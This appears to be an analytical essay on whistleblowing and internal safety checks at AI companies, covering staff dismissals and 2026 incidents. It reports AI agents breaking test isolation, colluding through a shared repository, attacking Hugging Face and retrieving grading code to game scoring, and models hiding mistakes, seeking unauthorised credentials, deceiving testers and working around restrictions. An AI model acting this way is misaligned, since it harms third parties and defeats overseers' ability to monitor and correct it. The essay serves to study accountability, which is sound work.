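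### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, covers Aschenbrenner's side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had told the board that the company's security was too weak, and had received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI said it dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers, and denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

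Jan Leike, who led the same team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time" and accused them of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products". According to The Next Web, OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the team in 2023. Leike said the team had been starved of resources, and OpenAI dissolved it after its two leaders left. Leike could raise the problem he saw directly with the people in charge, so if the reporting process failed, it failed when they decided how to respond. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the company's priorities, but they could check whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge if the company published how much computing power the team received.

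The public also learned that month about OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. These terms discouraged people from speaking once they no longer had a manager to fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which according to AIWI put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to an online post that AIWI cites, more than 500 former employees were bound for life.

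On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and asked the companies to accept four principles.

| What the signatories asked for | What OpenAI has done since |
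|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned pay for such criticism | Dropped the exit terms for most former staff and promised not to cancel earned shares |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Set up an anonymous hotline, but reports go to the company, which "may" tell the board |
| A culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff can raise risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Published a policy on raising concerns that mostly protects current workers |
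| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Made no such promise; trade secrets stay confidential unless the law protects the disclosure |

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of its board two weeks after Leike left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member at first but left the committee that September.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The criticism was fair, though the signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI conceded most on the exit terms, which were embarrassing and easy to drop. It conceded least on sharing confidential information with outsiders, which was again the main issue two years later.

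### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

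OpenAI had let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 8 October the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these groups oversee safety at the company. In the letter and in posts on X, each described what had happened.

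Korbak wrote that OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He was told this was because of how he had communicated with METR, but he received no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

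Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning people can check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. That work required a lot of contact with other organisations. He said that board members and senior executives knew about it, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Huo, Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

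OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to the press about a new, supposedly less monitorable kind of model. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of access for outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to specify how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

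OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims*, 2026).

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
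|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and the official reasons were a pretext | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Was contact with outside evaluators the problem? | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them so | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Did they share confidential information outside the company? | No | They "mishandled" information, but OpenAI has not said what it was or who received it |
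| Are colleagues now afraid to speak? | Yes | The company encourages critical debate and does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

Neither side disputes that working with METR was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The two sides disagree about the motive and about whether the three broke any rules. As of its 9 October statement, OpenAI had not disclosed which policies it meant or what the further breach was.

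More came out later that month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people who work on sensitive topics use disappearing messages to protect against hackers, but an employer could reasonably worry about a setting that deletes the record of what its staff told an outsider. The missing record may also leave the researchers unable to prove their innocence.

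On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. They asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

### Broken rules, retaliation or both

OpenAI's account could be true. A company has to protect its infrastructure from attackers and may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former employees. Worrying about AI in general is not a firing offence there, since 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter that the company endorsed. Wang had coined the term "pacing", but no public evidence so far shows that this contributed to her dismissal.

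The researchers' account could also be true, and so could a mixture of the two. A manager who already found Balesni's outside contacts annoying might have looked harder for a violation, found a real one and punished it more severely than usual. To detect that, someone would have to compare Balesni's treatment with that of other employees who broke the same rules, and only OpenAI has those records.

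*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) presents the dismissals as evidence against self-regulation. It argues that OpenAI promised evaluators access and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing information with them. The contradiction is less clear than it suggests, because a company can agree by contract to show an evaluator its records and still forbid its staff to discuss them in private chats. Its stronger point is that the public has only OpenAI's word for what happened.

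The law gives employees in this position little help. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Suppose the engineer with the three-week-old test result had mentioned it to METR while METR was investigating her company. An evaluator would need that kind of information to do its job. Company rules would determine whether she had done her duty or committed a firing offence, and according to the researchers, OpenAI was still writing those rules.

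None of the three has publicly described a specific hazard that they reported and OpenAI then ignored. So if the dismissals damaged the reporting chain, they probably did so by making other people less willing to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Staff who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals will tend to avoid anything like it, and the most cautious may stop talking to evaluators altogether. So far, the main public evidence that staff are afraid to speak comes from the three researchers, who have a personal interest in the matter but also know their former colleagues well.

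OpenAI could settle much of this without publishing secrets. The board's safety committee could appoint someone independent to read the evidence, hear the researchers, and publish a page on whether the violations were real and whether the punishment was normal. The company could also give staff the written rules the letter asked for.

The House Democrats' letter includes a much clearer case of a broken chain. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The employees reported a hazard to people with the power to fix it, and the company chose speed, which is close to what the sceptics predict. However, the account is based on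 a newspaper report and may leave out whatever the executives did in response.

### People who resigned in 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay about it in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Robinson thinks the industry's safety controls fail so often that it isn't fit to build minds more capable than ours, and he wants standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and had paused training on its most advanced ones until it had more safeguards.

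Robinson describes controls that fail repeatedly, which suggests that the company fixes incidents without fixing their causes, as Wells Fargo did with its sales cheating. The pause is evidence against this, although it came after the company's agents had broken into other people's systems.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust anyone else to do so responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

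Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An airline's head of safety would probably lose their job for making similar statements about flying.

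That is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming statements from its staff, but weaker evidence about whether objections change anything. Hubinger and Marks described a danger that the company's leaders also describe, and neither publicly asked the company to cancel a particular launch. Coxon objected to the race itself, and no release committee could have resolved that objection for him. The reporting chain is a poor model for such cases because the company already knows about the hazard and has decided to carry on.

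Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February with a two-page letter that warned "the world is in peril". 10News reports that he also found it difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. That concern is closer to a complaint about symbolic compliance, but he didn't tie it to a decision that outsiders could check. He was one of at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week, some with public farewells, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

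Resignations can also weaken internal accountability for everyone who stays. People whose job is to look for hazards are the most likely to notice the next one, and their teams sometimes close when they leave. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made its leader "chief futurist". The work may continue in other teams, but outsiders cannot easily find out.

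### Anonymous reports about OpenAI, xAI and Meta

Other insiders stay in their jobs and talk to journalists. AIWI found sixteen such cases between March 2025 and February 2026, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI. AIWI worked from public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm the details, so these are allegations, though some led to official investigations.

One case closely resembles the engineer's problem. In April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. If that is accurate, testing the wrong version was an ordinary result of the schedule, and an employee who objected would have had to get the company to change how it planned launches.

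In September 2025, more than 30 current and former data labellers at xAI said that its model Grok had produced sexual material involving children when users asked for it. The company's safety team had raised concerns internally, according to AIWI, but xAI didn't act on them. That team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Much of this material is illegal, so a better response would only have brought xAI into line with the law.

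In a different kind of failure, Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist all approved a 200-page internal document that allowed its chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. An employee who objected would have found that the people responsible for ethics had already approved it. Outside pressure came only because someone bypassed internal channels. After journalists revealed the document in August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

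Companies can also try to identify employees who talk to journalists. In February 2026, insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and compared them with news stories to work out who could have leaked. OpenAI is entitled to look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who had told a journalist about a hazard. Employees who know the tool exists may not trust an anonymous hotline either.

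### Six people who gave their names

AIWI has also published detailed accounts of six named people from AI and other technology companies. It chose these and the sixteen anonymous cases after reviewing more than 70. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company. In AIWI's view, each case led to some change at the company.

Jack Poulson spent about a month at Google asking for an explanation of a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google later abandoned the project. Timnit Gebru's manager at Google approved her research on the risks of AI for publication, but executives overruled the manager and blocked it. AIWI says Google pushed her out, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. At Microsoft, Shane Jones reported that an image generator could make violent and sexualised pictures. The company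 kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features.

The other three are Kokotajlo, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns.

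All six reported internally first, which fits the pattern among insiders who won SEC awards. But six cases chosen from more than 70 can't show how often people report internally first, let alone how often whistleblowers get results. Like Beri and Baker's sample, the collection probably over-represents people whose disclosures achieved something. Only three of the six raised concerns about AI or search at companies that now build frontier models, and some of those cases are years old.

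### Objections that never become news

When a company fixes a mistake that an employee found, it has little reason to publicize the fix, and the employee has no grievance to take to a reporter. Public cases therefore come mostly from objections that companies rejected, so counting them can give a badly misleading picture of how companies handle objections.

Three hypothetical companies are the same size, and staff at each notice 100 hazards a year. One in ten rejected objections reaches the press. At the first company, staff raise all 100 hazards and managers accept 90, so there is one news story. At the second, staff are frightened and raise only ten, and managers reject them all, so there is also one story. At the third, staff raise all 100 and managers accept half, so there are five stories. The third company looks the worst in the press, but it fixes 50 hazards and the second fixes none.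 The first and second look the same, although the first fixes 90.

OpenAI's long list of public cases could mean that its culture is worse than its rivals', or that its staff are used to arguing and it gets more press attention. The details of the cases are more useful than their number. Two accounts, from different insiders and different years, describe executives or schedules putting speed ahead of testing. That is harder to attribute to outspoken staff or press attention than a high total is.

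Two of the "Right to Warn" signatories had worked at Google DeepMind, and AIWI lists one of them, Neel Nanda, as a current employee. So at least one person there signed a public letter critical of the industry and kept his job. But the letter addressed AI companies in general rather than DeepMind in particular. Legal limits on what DeepMind's London staff may say could partly explain any shortage of public disputes there.

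It is hard to find cases where a frontier developer accepted a costly objection and the objector stayed. One possible example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. Engineers expressed concern internally, according to AIWI, and Anthropic kept refusing even after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Refusing was expensive, and no law required it. But the company's leaders seem to have shared the engineers' view, so the engineers' concerns may not have affected the decision.

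OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is another possible case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model did not meet the company's standards, but she was speaking on the company's behalf. An employee who had argued for the delay in private would probably never appear in a collection of whistleblower cases.

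## What internal checks did in release decisions and safety incidents

Outsiders rarely learn who argued for what inside an AI company, but they can look at what the company did. Enough is public about seven events from 2026 to compare who noticed the problem, who decided what to do, how long it took outsiders to find out, whether a law required the action, and what changed. All seven involve OpenAI or Anthropic, probably because these two disclose more than their rivals.

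### Models held back before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, hours after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

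This is the best public example so far of an internal check stopping a release. Staff found the problem, and OpenAI cancelled a planned launch even though no American law required it to. But OpenAI probably sacrificed less than this suggests. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

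The timing also makes the motive hard to judge. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation ten weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one day before its president signed the White House accord. A company under that much scrutiny might have cancelled the model even if its safety staff had little power.

GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks late. In August, OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

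By the time GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI had also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that models must pass before staff can use them. With this rule, as with the error budgets Kroll and colleagues describe, a researcher with a bad result doesn't have to win an argument two days before a launch.

These steps probably went beyond the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. The company said its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go further than the law requires. Promises made only in the Preparedness Framework, like those made only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may therefore not be legally binding.

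Anthropic made a similar decision in April, when it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. No law required the restriction, which Anthropic announced along with the model after finding the problem in its own tests.

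It is reasonable to ask whether calling Mythos "too dangerous to release" was partly advertising. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic had not invented the danger, though it may also have gained from the publicity.

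The restriction also lasted only two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Still, two months is useful to a company with software to repair. And the practice spread. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI and Google now also limit their most cyber-capable models to vetted users. When all three leading companies are this cautious, none of them loses many customers to the others because of it.

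Withholding a model from release does not limit what it might do inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and Mills points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the one at Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of agents, with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of what they could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.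 Many had started looking for ways to cheat because a mistake had made their assigned task impossible.

The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, which suggests that Hugging Face went public before OpenAI's staff understood what had happened.

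*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another incident, on 19 July, in which five agents got into the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

The reporting chain failed mostly at noticing the problem. Fearless engineers and attentive executives can't help if nobody is watching the agents. But OpenAI seems to have had warnings, including one that two employees reportedly gave executives about poor monitoring. Koch and his co-authors add that OpenAI had already caught agents breaking out of their confinement to collude, and still failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

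In September, OpenAI disclosed an incident that fits this account. Models had used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were meant to be separate, and the July agents communicated through the same repository. If staff understood before July that models were using the repository this way, the case resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged O-rings.

METR's investigation is the most detailed outside look at any AI incident so far. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

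The investigation also had important limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that knowing a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but few auditors would be comfortable with this arrangement.

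The investigators' agreed scope covered the agents but excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. This is the biggest gap for the study of internal accountability. The report describes in great detail how hundreds of agents organised themselves, but gives much less information about how a company with a safety committee, a hotline and a monitoring team failed to see them.

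According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for independent researchers to also investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

AI executives outside OpenAI also demanded details within days. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee therefore had a visible role, but only after the harm was done. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

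A court may now decide whether the law required OpenAI to do better. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53's reporting deadline may not have applied, because nobody was physically hurt and the models were being tested at the time.

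A better internal check would have helped the people at Hugging Face regardless of how the lawsuit ends, but the outcome affects whether that check would have gone beyond legal compliance. If California wins, proper containment was already required by law, and the check would mainly have helped OpenAI obey it. If California loses, the check would have added protection that the law didn't require.

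### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI says it paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for longer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. These pauses were expensive, and no law specified them. But OpenAI was responding to a public embarrassment, so the pauses are better evidence that it can learn from an accident than that it can prevent one.

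On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from the previous October, so outsiders waited up to 11 months to hear about them. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI blamed its own insufficient security controls and models that had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of them. That fits the research on workplace accidents, where machine guards did more good than training in how to talk about safety.

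OpenAI also announced a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

This improves on OpenAI's general process for safety concerns, which has no deadline, but it has two weaknesses. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally go on a slower track, even though outsiders most need to know about those cases because their own systems may be affected. The appeal also ends with senior leaders, who may have the most to lose from publication. An appeal to the board's safety committee would be more convincing.

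Koch and his co-authors doubt that voluntary disclosure will work. They list further incidents that became public after July, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. They write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

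OpenAI now wants some internal checks to be compulsory. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements. If legislators base a law on OpenAI's own practice, OpenAI will already comply with it, so they have good reason to ask what that practice leaves out.

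### Claude on real websites

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. The timing suggests that Anthropic checked its own tests because of what had happened at OpenAI, so an accident at one company may have served as a warning to another, even though AI labs have no equivalent of the aviation system that exists for this purpose.

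Anthropic then searched much more widely. By September it had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It told everyone affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

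On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

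A search of 481 million transcripts in September did not settle the matter, probably because Anthropic was then looking for models that had reached the internet by accident. That search would miss a model that misused access it was supposed to have. Internal checks find the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and both companies expanded their lists after each discovery.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it did no known damage, but a detective who took it seriously could have spent two months on it before the correction arrived.

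Anthropic still deserves some credit. Its own staff found the tip, told the police and published the case even though it was embarrassing, and there is no sign that anyone else would have traced a message in a spam folder to an AI company. Anthropic also suspended internet access even though this made its evaluations less realistic, and it is hard to name a law that clearly required the suspension.

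### Promises to pause

Companies also face pressure to weaken the rules they wrote for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise. As Perrigo reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

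Anthropic gave serious reasons for replacing its old promise. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company probably could not achieve some of the promised security for very capable models without government help. In place of the promise, it committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

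Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called such changes "moving the goalposts". They said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI, for example, has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

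This looks a lot like the loosening that sceptics of internal accountability predict. Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be correct, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. The difference was that keeping the promise might soon have become expensive.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about two months after weakening its policy. So a company can behave cautiously without a strict written promise, and the wording of a framework predicts a company's behavior rather poorly. Weakening the policy mainly hurts employees who disagree with the company's leaders. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a sentence and ask why training was continuing. Now she has to persuade the leaders that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the danger is significant, and the leaders decide whether both are true.

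### METR's check on Anthropic's threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. If models make research much faster, the company and everyone else have less time to notice and fix problems. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration.

METR studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster too.

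On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold. The company said it based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

That wording matters. If the acceleration METR measured was already enough to cross the threshold, Anthropic missed something in its own data when it wrote its August report. If only future models will cross it, the company was early rather than late. Outsiders can't tell which is true because of the redactions. METR could tell, or at least come closer, but it can't publish its reasoning.

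No law set this threshold or required Anthropic to give METR access. But a company selling shares may not mislead investors about important facts, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had legal reasons to put the threshold in the filing. Investor protection law may have helped make a fact about safety public.

The episode is a fairly encouraging model for internal accountability. METR, an outside organization with real access, publicly disagreed with the company, and within a week the company's position changed or at least became clearer. METR would have had nothing to measure without that access, and the August report would have remained the only account if METR had not been involved.

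### The seven events compared

| Event | Who noticed the problem | Who decided | When outsiders learned of it | Did a law require the action? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its promise to pause (February) | Anthropic's leaders, who thought the old promise unworkable | Anthropic | When it published the new policy | No | A pause now depends on two judgements by its leaders |
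| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic's testers | Anthropic | When it announced the model | No | Selected organisations got access first; a similar model went on general release in June |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face announced it first | OpenAI, after the event | 5 days after the attack began; 10 days for OpenAI's role | A court will decide | Two-week training pause, more monitoring and isolation, outside investigation |
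| Claude sends police a false tip (July) | Anthropic, about two months later | Anthropic | Police after about two months; the public in October | Unclear | Anthropic told the police and published the case |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI's testers | OpenAI | Before the planned launch | No | A successor came out in November |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations (October) | Anthropic's own review | Anthropic | In the report that described the problem | Probably not | Less realistic but safer evaluations |
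| Anthropic's risk report understates acceleration (August to November) | METR | Anthropic | About three months after the report | Partly, through rules on misleading statements | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |

Three of these actions restrained the company and clearly or probably went beyond its legal duty: the restriction of Mythos Preview, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the suspension of internet access. So did OpenAI's training pauses in July and August. Together, these cases are enough to reject the strongest sceptical claim, that internal checks never stop anything expensive unless a law requires it.

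They are much weaker evidence that internal checks work without outside pressure. Only the Mythos restriction came before the Hugging Face break-in. The others came within three months after the break-in, while journalists, legislators and prosecutors were paying close attention to both companies. If AI companies are like the factories in Short and Toffel's study, the caution of autumn 2026 is unlikely to last once that attention moves elsewhere.

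The internal checks also worked better before releases than while agents were running. In pre-release tests, staff found serious problems with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, and managers acted. When agents were running, in tests or in everyday internal use, problems went unnoticed for a week, two months or longer. A scheduled pre-release test has an owner, a deadline and a decision attached to it, but monitoring thousands of agents around the clock has these only if the company deliberately supplies them. The American state laws also concentrate on releases, so the law and the internal checks were both weakest at roughly the same point, the monitoring of agents already running.

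Outsiders first revealed the Hugging Face attack, at least one of OpenAI's later incidents and the understatement in Anthropic's risk report. The companies found most of the rest themselves, including several cases that nobody else would likely have traced to them. But much of that searching began only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so outsiders deserve part of the credit for what the companies found.

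### Why these events give no success rate

The seven events in the table are too few to show how often internal checks work. Even if they were a random sample and the checks had worked in three of them, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

The known events are also not a random sample. Companies have reason to publicize cancelling a model for safety reasons, but not overruling their testers to release one on schedule. If nothing goes wrong after such a release, outsiders may never learn there was a dispute. Known failures are similarly skewed toward those that the victim could detect. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it had a security team and a great deal to protect. A small website might never have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker.

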